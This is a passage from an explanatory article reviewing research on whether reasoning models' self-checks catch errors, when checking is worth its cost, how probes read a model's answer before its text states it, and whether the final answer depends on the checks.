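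These local checks look more useful. Where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, another Gemini model judged 64% of the original steps correct and 84% of the replacements. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% against 5%). The improvement is probably real, but if 64% of the originals and 84% of the replacements were right, both were right in at least 48% of the pairs, even though one was supposed to contradict the other. Either the judge missed many errors, or many of the "corrections" refined steps that had nothing wrong with them.

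The verdicts also depended on whether there was an error, which one would not expect of a ritual. In the three reasoning models, 78.1% of the steps that received a positive comment were correct, compared with 66.2% of those with an uncertain comment and 45.6% of those with a negative one. These percentages are not detection rates, because a model that comments positively on nearly every step could produce them and still approve most of its wrong steps.

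Planted errors give a more direct measure, because the researcher knows where they are. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models corrected an inserted error while continuing the trace in 27% of cases. The other cases were not all failures, since a model can also reach the right answer without mentioning the error.

A result on logic puzzles may help to explain why small checks do better than large ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a proposed solution satisfied a set of logical constraints. To remove the influence of the base rate, it uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of valid solutions a model accepts and the share of invalid ones it rejects. In terms of the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, this is

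$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{d + (1 - f)}{2}$$

A model that always approves has d = 0 and f = 0, so it scores 0.5 however many solutions are valid. When asked for a brief verdict on a whole solution, ten of the twelve models scored at this chance level because they called nearly everything valid or nearly everything invalid. When asked about one constraint at a time, eleven of the twelve did better, scoring from 0.67 to 1.00.

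### Agents that can test their work

Detection rates are easier to measure when a model acts on a computer, because its checks produce output that others can inspect. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten *terminal agents*, language models that carry out tasks by typing commands. In one task, the agent had to complete a mathematical proof in a formal language. It wrote a full proof, ran the proof checker, got an error message, fixed the faulty line and ran the checker again.

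Each model attempted 89 tasks three times. Three language models read the records and voted on where the agent had first produced a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official test to find out whether the solution was right before the agent checked it.

Their definitions matter for interpreting the results. A check must produce external evidence, such as by running a test or inspecting a file, so saying "looks correct" does not count. They count an error as detected if it appears in the output of the first round of checks, even if the agent fails to notice it. But a very narrow check, such as confirming that a file exists, counts as a pass if it succeeds.

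| Measure | Average of ten agents | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solutions that are right | 31.9% | 12.0% | 49.2% |
| Agent makes a check | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Wrong solutions detected | 61.4% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Right solutions passed | 90.3% | 92.6% | 91.5% |
| Detected errors repaired | 49.4% | 23.7% | 75.5% |
| Final solutions that are right | 57.3% | 26.6% | 78.7% |

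The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases, so we can't tell whether a solution was right just from the fact that they checked it. The results of the checks are informative, since they exposed 61.43% of wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of right ones. These checks are clearly not rituals, although they missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions.

GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its errors than Qwen3.5-9B, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but it repaired three times as large a share of the errors it detected. Across the ten agents, the repair rate correlated almost perfectly with final accuracy (r = 0.98). This correlation does not show that better repair is the main cause of better performance, because repairs count directly toward the final score and a model that is good at solving tasks will probably also be good at fixing its errors.

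A second result from smaller models suggests that errors can be hard to fix even once they are found. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that four open instruction-tuned models fail mainly because they do not detect errors as they write. But even when shown where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

#### What a pass is worth

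After a passed check, a solution in the study of terminal agents was right only 51.52% of the time. That sounds like a coin toss, but few of the solutions had been right to begin with. *Odds Law* (2026) states the relevant form of Bayes' rule. If o is the odds that an answer is right, then

$$o_{\text{after a pass}} = o_{\text{before}} \times \frac{\text{share of right answers passed}}{\text{share of wrong answers passed}}$$

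The average agent passes about 90% of right solutions and about 39% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 2.3. Before the check, the probability that a solution was right was 32%, which is odds of 0.47. After a pass, the odds are about 1.1, a probability of 52%. A ritual check passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its multiplier is 1 and its approval should not change a reader's confidence.

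Three passes would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by about 13, but only if the checks made their mistakes independently. When a model adds the same numbers in the same way three times, none of the checks will catch a misreading of the question, so together they raise the odds by far less.

#### Teaching agents to check

Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller agents to check better. They had each agent produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the agent only on the stronger model's part. Averaged over the three agents, the gain in accuracy between the first and final solution grew from 19.7 to 27.0 points. Training on the stronger model's complete solutions raised the gain to only 24.0 points.

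Corrective traces, by contrast, failed in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. The agents could run real tests and learned from repairs of their own mistakes, while the Llama and Qwen models were trained on corrections of mistakes that Qwen3-8B had made. Either difference could explain why only the agents' training worked.

### The value of a check

Whether a check raises accuracy depends on five quantities. Let p be the chance that the current answer is wrong, d the detection rate and r the chance that the model repairs an error it has detected. Let f be the false-alarm rate and h the chance that a false alarm leads the model to spoil a right answer. A check gains an answer when the answer was wrong, the check flagged it and the repair succeeded, which happens with probability p·d·r. It loses one when the answer was right, the check raised a false alarm and the model then changed to a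 wrong answer. The expected change in accuracy is therefore

$$\Delta = p\,d\,r - (1-p)\,f\,h$$

The earlier *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures how often a model keeps a right answer (here 1 − f·h) and how often it corrects a wrong one (here d·r), but it does not distinguish failures to detect an error from failures to repair it.

For a pure ritual, d and f are both zero, so Δ is zero and the check only adds computation. But a gain in accuracy does not prove that the checks detect errors. If a model discards half of its answers at random and tries again, d and f are both 0.5, so its alarms carry no information about which answers are wrong. Accuracy still rises if the second attempts fix more answers than they spoil.

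The following illustrative example takes d = 0.61 and f = 0.10 from the terminal agents and assumes r = 0.5 and h = 0.2. Its figures are per 100 answers.

| | Error chance 40% | Error chance 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| False alarms | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Alarms that point to a real error | 80% | 11% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| Right answers spoiled | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Net change | +11.0 | −1.4 |

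The same check, done with the same skill, is very useful in the 40% column and harmful in the 2% column. At an error chance of 2%, there are about eight false alarms for every error caught, so with r = 0.5 the check helps only if fewer than about one false alarm in 16 spoils an answer. At 40%, it helps whatever the value of h. This is the best argument against re-checking easy sums, and it holds even if the checks can catch errors.

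Setting Δ to zero gives the error chance at which a check starts to help:

$$p^* = \frac{f\,h}{d\,r + f\,h}$$

In the example, this is about 6%, and real data give a similar value. *REIN* (2026), which trains a model both to reflect on a draft and to decline to answer when the draft is unreliable, reports that reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The break-even point is 0.9/(11.0 + 0.9), or about 7.5%. If these rates held, reflection would lower the accuracy of a model that already got more than about 92.5% of its drafts right.

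The same number limits what repeated checking can achieve. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the rates of keeping correct answers and repairing wrong ones as constant across rounds. Accuracy then approaches 1 − p*, where each round spoils as many answers as it repairs. In practice, accuracy may level off sooner, because the errors that survive several rounds are probably the ones the model is worst at finding.

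The formula underestimates the terminal agents' gain. Multiplying each agent's error chance by its detection and repair rates and averaging the results gives about 18.5 points, before subtracting any spoiled solutions, but the measured gain was 25.4 points. The formula describes a single check, and the detection rate covers only the first round of checks, so the agents presumably found and repaired more errors later.

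### Paying for the tokens

A check that raises accuracy can still be too expensive. If a right answer is worth V, a token costs c and the check uses T tokens, the check pays for itself when

$$V\,\Delta > c\,T$$

The early-stopping results give a rough estimate of how many tokens each additional right answer takes. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B generated 2,843 tokens per problem after its first detected candidate answer, and this text raised accuracy by 3.0 points. That is about 95,000 tokens for each additional right answer, or the length of 16 complete responses. On AIME 2024, it was about 130,000 tokens. This seems excessive for practice problems, but it would be well worth it for a calculation in a bridge design.

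*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compared several ways of using extra tokens on mathematics problems. Checking only selected answers avoided many harmful changes, and an explicit check worked better than letting the model continue. But the most efficient option was to allow a longer first attempt. A positive Δ is therefore not quite enough to justify a check, because the same tokens might have prevented the error if the model had used them in its first attempt.

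If checking has a price and most answers are right, a model should check selectively. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) works out the best policy when a cheap signal gives the probability w that an answer is right, and a costly check can settle the matter. Take the cost of the costly check as 1, the cost of accepting a wrong answer as a, and the cost of rejecting a right one as b. The expected costs are a(1 − w) for accepting, b·w for rejecting and 1 for checking, so checking is the cheapest choice when

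$$\frac{1}{b} \le w \le 1 - \frac{1}{a}$$

With a = 20 and b = 5, for example, the model should check its answer when w is between 0.2 and 0.95. It should accept the answer if w is higher, and discard it and start again without checking if w is lower. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) derives related conditions for step-by-step checking and warns of overthinking on simple questions.

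Most checks in reasoning traces don't conclusively show whether an answer is right, so they will usually be worth making over a narrower range. The policy also assumes that w is a good estimate. A model that is confident in its wrong answers will skip the checks it needs, and one that re-checks whatever looks like a result is not using w at all.

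## Do models check more when they are unsure?

A model can check selectively only if it has some signal of its own chance of error and its checks follow that signal. The higher share of rechecks on some easy benchmarks suggests that the checks don't follow it. But a benchmark's difficulty is a crude measure of doubt, because a model can be unsure about one step of an easy problem and sure about most steps of a hard one. Several research groups have therefore measured doubt within the trace and compared it with what the model writes next.

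### Doubt just before a reflection

The simplest measure is *entropy*, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If p(v) is the probability of token v, then

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, computed it for every token that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote on 1,319 GSM8K problems. Steps just before a reflection had an average entropy of 0.734, compared with 0.599 for other steps, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. In a random pair with one step of each kind, the step before the reflection would have the higher entropy about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no connection.

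The connection is therefore weak. It may also have little to do with doubt about the answer, since entropy rises wherever several wordings would work equally well. The comparison also pools all problems, so the connection could partly arise because harder problems have both higher entropy and more reflection. In this model, reflections took up 23% of the tokens on GSM8K and 36% on the harder MATH-500. Long and colleagues found the opposite trend between MATH-500 and AIME, although they used different models and a stricter definition of reflection than keywords such as "Wait".

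Yan and colleagues also looked at the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They computed a "reflection direction" by averaging the activations at the start of reflection steps and subtracting the average for other steps. How far the activations pointed in this direction at the end of a trace helped to predict whether the answer was right. The AUROC, the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.77 and 0.85 for two distilled models but only 0.56 for QwQ-32B. Guessing gives 0.5. They conclude that uncertainty triggers reflection. However, they measured the activations after the model had finished reflecting, so the result may only show that traces with many reflections tend to end in wrong answers.

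Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found a small set of internal features that raise or lower the probability of the word "wait". Changing these features led to different kinds of text, including restarts, expressions of uncertainty and double-checking. A count of "wait" therefore combines behaviours that may have different causes.

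A much larger study found no general link between entropy and changes of strategy. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o label the traces in which the model switched strategies. In 723,200 traces from the smallest model, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a switch by 2.05 on crosswords, 1.19 on sliding-block puzzles and 0.58 on mathematics. The pooled figure was 0.77, with a confidence interval that includes 1. They averaged entropy over the whole response, which could have hidden a brief spike just before a switch.

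Making the model try again after a cue to reconsider raised its accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the benefit was greater where entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was high. But on mathematics, the model did not change its approach more often on its own when entropy was high.

### Reading the answer before the text gives it

A more direct way to measure doubt is to test which answer the model favors as it reasons, and how strongly. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, using two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

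Their main tool was a probe. They first collected complete responses to MMLU questions and recorded the activations at every token. They then cut each trace at a random point and trained the probe to predict, from the activations up to the cut, which option the model would finally choose. The target was the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. In simplified form, the probe computes

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\left(W\sum_{t}\alpha_t h_t\right)$$

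Here $h_t$ is the activation at token t, and $\alpha_t$ is a learned weight that determines how much that token counts. The matrix W turns the weighted average into four scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Applying the probe after each step of a new trace gives a running estimate such as "90% B". The probe's top choice matched DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88% of the time on new MMLU questions, averaged over all positions. A probe that used only one token's activation matched it 32% of the time, so the information is spread over the text.

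For the second estimate, the researchers ended the reasoning at the same point and forced an answer, as Zhai and colleagues did, then read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. This method uses the whole model rather than a small classifier, but forcing an answer at that point is an unusual condition for the model, and small models performed poorly under it.

For comparison, another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the text up to the cut and labelled it with the answer the reasoning model seemed to favour, or "N/A" if the text did not yet show one. If the probe and the forced answer already match the final answer while this monitor still outputs "N/A", the reasoning model is writing as if the question were open when its answer is largely settled. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

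On MMLU, this was common from the first step. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

To put a number on the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of each method rose over the trace. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the activations or the forced answers:

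| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for gpt-oss-120b. Part of the gap also comes from the monitor's instructions to answer "N/A" rather than guess early. A monitor instructed to guess earlier might have named the answer sooner from the same text.

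The probe can also end the reasoning once its confidence passes a threshold. The paper's abstract reports that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy". The detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 show savings of 68% on MMLU, at a threshold of 95%, and 50% on GPQA-Diamond, at a threshold of 80%. In both cases the early answers kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that answered 90% of questions correctly would drop to about 87%.

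### Turning points and routine rechecks

Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that "Wait" and "Actually" are not just for show, even if models write long traces about questions they have already settled. They had Gemini mark each *inflection point*, a step where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders its earlier reasoning. Then they separated DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces into those where the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end (215 of 522) and the rest.

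The confident traces had 0.020 turning points per step, and the others had 0.045. In a trace of 50 steps, that would be about one turning point compared with two. The pattern was similar for gpt-oss-120b (0.053 and 0.096). The abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts is stronger than these numbers support. The less confident group also includes traces in which the probe began at 85% and hardly moved.

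Still, a twofold difference in two large models is good evidence that changes of course are not purely performative. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3, and the probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to a new answer.

Reconsideration usually tracks shifts in the probe less closely. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift as it did elsewhere, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results for gpt-oss-120b were inconsistent, and the trends changed with the choice of window and threshold. It is therefore unclear whether a shift in the activations triggers the written reconsideration or the other way round.

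The two main results are compatible because they concern different parts of the reasoning trace. On an easy question, the trace can consist mostly of restating the question, going through options and confirming results, none of which changes the answer. Turning points make up only a few percent of the steps, and they can depend on how unsure the model is even if the other steps do not.

The turning-point labels mostly exclude routine rechecks. Gemini was instructed to "only flag genuine course changes, not normal step-by-step reasoning". If a model writes "Let me double-check", adds the same numbers and gets the same sum, Gemini should probably leave the passage unmarked, although some such passages may have been labelled as reconsiderations. A trace could therefore contain many confirmatory checks and almost no turning points. The study gives evidence that doubt prompts rethinks and corrections,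 but it does not test whether doubt prompts the checks that make up most of the reflection in other studies. The labels also favour a positive result, since a step that changes course is more likely to occur where the answer is changing.

### When the first guess disagrees with the working

An unstated conflict between a model's first guess and its working may trigger some unnecessary rechecks. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a model forms an immediate guess when it reads a question, and keeps reflecting if its working leads to a different answer. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess 2. Its working gave the correct answer, 3, but it kept checking.

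To measure the guess, they closed the reasoning before it began and collected 64 immediate answers to each question. For numerical questions, the conflict is the average distance between these guesses $g_i$ and the answer a that the model reaches after reasoning:

$$D = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}|g_i - a|$$

For multiple-choice questions, conflict is the share of guesses that differ from the answer a. The models tested were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, and the tasks were counting letters, logic questions and AIME problems. On letter counting with Chinese prompts, logic and AIME 2024, responses were 21% to 43% longer in the half with more conflict than in the other half. The models took about equally long to reach their first answer in both halves, so the extra text came afterwards and probably did not reflect harder problems. However, each half of the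 AIME set has only 15 problems, and a measure of conflict based on distance may partly track the size of the answer.

Dang and colleagues then intervened on the distilled model in two ways. In one experiment, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it had stated an answer and let it continue from its own working. The reduction is the share of the text after the first answer that disappeared:

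| Problem set | Tokens with question | Tokens without | First answer at token | Reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 541 | 453 | 259 | 31% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 1,082 | 783 | 245 | 36% | 73.4% → 72.9% |
| Logic | 6,321 | 5,858 | 4,922 | 33% | 27.2% → 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 10,796 | 7,706 | 5,023 | 54% | 63.3% → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13,429 | 10,303 | 4,323 | 34% | 36.7% → 46.7% |

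The gains on AIME are one and three problems out of 30. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvements on the harder sets largely to responses that previously got stuck repeating themselves.

This shows that much of the later text was dispensable, but not that the guess caused it. A careful checker also returns to the question to make sure it read it correctly. Careful checking would be impossible without the question too, so any account of checking predicts less checking in that case.

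Their other experiment targeted the guess itself. They fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a statement about each word, such as how many times a letter occurs in it, and then asked the same question. For words where the guess and the working had agreed, false statements lengthened responses from 355 to 455 tokens. For words where they had disagreed, true statements shortened responses from 601 to 412 tokens. The baseline in both cases was a model fine-tuned on statements about other words, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the change. This is fairly strong evidence that conflict between the guess and the working causes extra checking, at least when one distilled model counts letters.

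Such checks respond to something like doubt, but that doubt is often a poor guide to error. DeepSeek-R1 counted letters correctly 99.2% of the time after reasoning, while its most common guess was right only 55.8% of the time. The guess and the reasoned answer must therefore have disagreed on at least 43% of questions, and the reasoned answer was correct in at least 98% of those disagreements. A disagreement could have been a more useful warning for the distilled model, whose reasoned answers were right only 73.3% of the time.

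The evidence covers only questions whose answer is a number or a listed option. It is hard to say what an immediate guess would be for an essay or a proof.

### Do models have the information they need to stop?

A model's activations may already contain a better signal than its first guess. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a candidate answer was correct, rather than which answer the model would give. They took traces from six open models on mathematics and logic problems and split them at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash found and graded the candidate answer in each part, and the probe was given the last layer's activation at the end of that part.

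On new problems from the same set, nearly all the probes had an AUROC above 0.7, and the best exceeded 0.9. Their probabilities were also mostly well *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be right were right. In many cases a weighted sum of the activations worked as well as a small neural network. For an 8-billion-parameter distilled model, a probe trained on MATH problems did equally well on GSM8K (0.83), but one trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on logic questions. So the signal does not generalize to every subject.

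Whether an answer would be correct was partly predictable before the model stated it. Zhang and colleagues report that predictions were 79% accurate at the end of a passage and about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through. These figures are less impressive given that about 77% of this model's candidate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would do nearly as well. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end of a passage is better evidence because it does not depend on the share of right answers.

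They then stopped the same model at the first candidate answer whose probe score reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer and accuracy was 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of candidate answers was up to five points less accurate for the same reduction in tokens. Dang and colleagues later tried the method on letter counting with their distilled model, which wrote about 25% fewer tokens with almost unchanged accuracy. However, responses with high conflict were still 30% longer than the others.

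Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use that information efficiently. The second part is harder to establish. The probe was trained on hundreds of problems with an answer key, which the model does not have while it writes. A pattern that a separate classifier can detect may have no influence on the model's next token. Their experiment also shows only that the model continues after answers that are probably right. It might continue even more often after answers that are probably wrong, which would mean it uses the signal too cautiously.

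It is also unclear how much the probe's predictions depend on the particular answer rather than the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that pass each token through the same layers several times. A probe applied to the reasoning before the answer appeared did not measurably improve a prediction based on the question, the model's token probabilities and the agreement among four sampled answers. But that prediction requires four finished answers, while the probe can be used as the model produces the first. Even when all the sampled answers agreed, the probe had an AUROC of 0.69, though only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong.

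Other work uses such signals without establishing how the model itself uses them. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues train a probe to rate each reasoning step as the model writes it, so that a program can choose the best of several possible next steps.

An early answer can also be stable before the model has done any real work. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that answered "0" to 27 forced-answer prompts in a row, over nearly half of its trace, before working out the correct answer, −24/25. But *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an audit of ten stopping methods, finds that correct intermediate answers sometimes become wrong as reasoning continues. It also finds that some models keep reasoning in the final answer after a forced stop, which offsets part of the reduction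 in length.

### Can training connect checks to confidence?

Information in a model's activations does not automatically appear in its text. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* reports that when four instruction-tuned models had to state their confidence after each step, their answers separated mistaken steps from sound ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56, which is close to guessing.

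The models did revise their reasoning when written doubt was inserted into it. Inserting a confidence of 10% rather than 95% at a mistaken step raised the share of corrections by 4 to 23 percentage points. At correct steps, the same change led the models to abandon valid reasoning, which lowered the share of problems solved by up to 23 points.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, tried to improve models' stated confidence through training. They had two small conventional models answer each GSM8K training problem ten times and used the percentage of correct answers as the confidence label. They then fine-tuned the models to state that number after their answer. The training scored only the confidence statement, but it changed parameters the models also use for reasoning, so it could affect how they reason.

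After training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model checked its own work in 20% of responses, up from under 1.5%, although the training included no examples of checking. Most of the checks occurred when its stated confidence was low. Responses in the lowest confidence group were nearly five times as long as those of the original model, while confident responses were short. On GSM8K, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%.

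Most of this effect depended on meaningful labels, since average length increased by 62 tokens with the real labels but by only about 13 with random ones. This suggests that learning to estimate its own success made the model write more, and perhaps check more, when it was likely to fail.

The model stated its confidence after it had finished the working and the answer, so low stated confidence cannot have caused the extra checks. An earlier internal estimate may have led to both, or the model may have learned to report low confidence whenever its trace was long and hesitant.

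## Does the final answer depend on the checks?

Even an accurate check is useless if it doesn't affect the model's answer. Researchers test whether it does by altering the text of the check or stopping the model from writing it.

### Altering the numbers in a step

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure how much each sentence of a trace affects the model's answer. They first record the answer the model gives after its complete trace, whether right or wrong. Then they cut the trace just after the sentence they want to test, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives the same answer.

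They repeat this after altering the sentence by adding a random nonzero whole number between −3 and 3 to the numbers in it, which leaves its wording and length almost unchanged. If a sentence contains no numbers, they delete it. They measure the step's effect as the change in probability.

A step can have little effect simply because the text before it already settles the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure the effect again after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps. If $s$ is the step, $C$ the earlier steps, $s'$ and $C'$ their altered versions, and $y^*$ the model's answer, the *True-Thinking Score* is

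$$\text{TTS} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big|+\big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

The difference with $C$ shows whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier working is intact, and the difference with $C'$ shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier working is unreliable.

Take the sum of the multiples of 3 up to 20, where the model reaches 63 and then writes "12 + 15 + 18 = 45, and 18 + 45 = 63". An altered version of this check might be "13 + 13 + 20 = 46, and 17 + 48 = 61". The probabilities below, for the answer 63, are invented:

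| Earlier steps | Original check | Altered check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Numbers altered | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.30)/2, or 0.16. The check hardly matters when the first calculation is intact, but it often brings the model back to 63 when the calculation is garbled. If a second model ignored the check, its differences might be 0.001 and 0.003, for a score of 0.002. Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative.

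### How many steps affect the answer?

On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score of the eight models compared. A few steps had most of the influence. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average step score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

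These figures cover all steps, so they don't show how many checks are decorative. Zhao and colleagues sorted the low-scoring steps by type, using cues such as the words "check" and "verify", and found that most were intermediate calculations. Some were checks, but this breakdown doesn't show what share of all checks score low. Calculations may make up most of the low-scoring steps only because they make up most of the traces.

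Some of the low-scoring calculations are probably essential. Zhao and colleagues ask for the answer immediately after each step, so they miss any effect the step has through later ones. Suppose a model makes an error in the second line of a twenty-line calculation. The probability that it can give the final answer at that point is near zero whether the line is right or wrong, so the line scores near zero. Yet the error could make every later line wrong. Later steps did score higher on average, as expected if the method undervalues early ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not capture every causal pathway.

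This problem should matter less for a check that follows a stated answer, because the model can already give that answer without further work. But even a high score would not prove that such a check detects errors. The model may copy the last number in its context, answering 63 after the original check and 61 after the altered one. Its answer would then depend on the check even if the model never compared the check's result with the stated answer.

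### Should a correct check score low?

When the earlier working is sound, even a careful check should leave the answer unchanged, so a low score for dependence on the check does not distinguish a careful check from an empty one. Altering the check can also make a careful model look careless, because a model that detects the error in the altered numbers will keep its answer.

The measurement with altered earlier steps is meant to separate these cases. A score at or below the 0.005 threshold means that the two differences add up to at most 0.01, so the step changed the probability by no more than one percentage point even when the earlier numbers were wrong. The small effect therefore cannot be explained by the earlier steps being intact.

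Altering a check may have little effect, whether or not the context is also altered, simply because the altered context still contains the answer. In one printed example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x, then wrote "Check:" and repeated the derivation. Altering the check changed the probability of cot x by less than one part in 100 billion in either context. However, the earlier steps already ended in "cot x". Zhao and colleagues alter only numbers in the context, so "cot x" would have remained, and the model didn't need the check in either case.

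Another example is more convincing. A model calculated the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute", recalculated it to more decimal places, and got 4.14 again. Because this answer is a number, the alteration should have removed it from the earlier text. Every sentence of the check still scored below 0.005, so the correct recalculation hardly helped the model recover 4.14.

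Scoring one sentence at a time may also underestimate the effect of checks. If a check runs over four sentences, then when Zhao and colleagues test the fourth, they also garble the first three, which count as "earlier steps". A model that relied on the check as a whole might make little use of one correct sentence surrounded by wrong numbers.

### Removing steps and making a model use them

Zhao and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring steps from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B and had the model answer from the remaining steps. The model kept most of its accuracy on MATH with half of the steps removed. When they removed the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly.

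This shows that the model could read the answer from half the trace, but it may have needed the other half to find that answer, since lines that are later discarded can help a model write the ones that remain.

A training experiment by Zhao and colleagues addresses this objection more directly. They fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 MATH traces with half the steps removed, then tested it on new problems. Its responses on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 88%. On GSM8K, responses fell from 349 to 279 tokens and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The abstract reports a 66% reduction on MATH, but 488 tokens is about two-thirds of 732, so the reduction was one-third. The model evidently didn't need all the steps it had been writing, though the experiment doesn't show how many of the omitted steps were checks.

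The most direct evidence about checks comes from *steering*, changing a model's activations while it reads or writes. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. Adding this difference to a step's activations should make the model treat the step more like one that matters.

They tested this on cases in which a model had answered correctly despite an error planted in one step. Steering should make the model follow the planted error and answer wrongly. With the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AMC problems, this happened in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The effect was much weaker in a distilled Llama model (17.6%, compared with 3.5% for a random change).

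They then looked at checks that a model had ignored. In these cases, the earlier steps contained errors and a low-scoring check contained the correct working, but the model followed the errors. Steering the model to use the check recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of cases, depending on the layer.

The 51% comes from the most effective layer, and some of the wrong answers may have been easy to change. In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to make models disregard a misleading step. Random changes of the same size turned 21% to 77% of the wrong answers into right ones, depending on the model and problem set. The comparison is imperfect, because disturbing a misleading step should help more than disturbing a correct check, but the 51% may still overstate how often steering made a model use the check itself.

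### Banning "Wait"

Altering a check shows whether the model relies on what it has written. To measure how well the model does without writing the check, researchers can suppress it, most simply by banning the words that usually introduce one.

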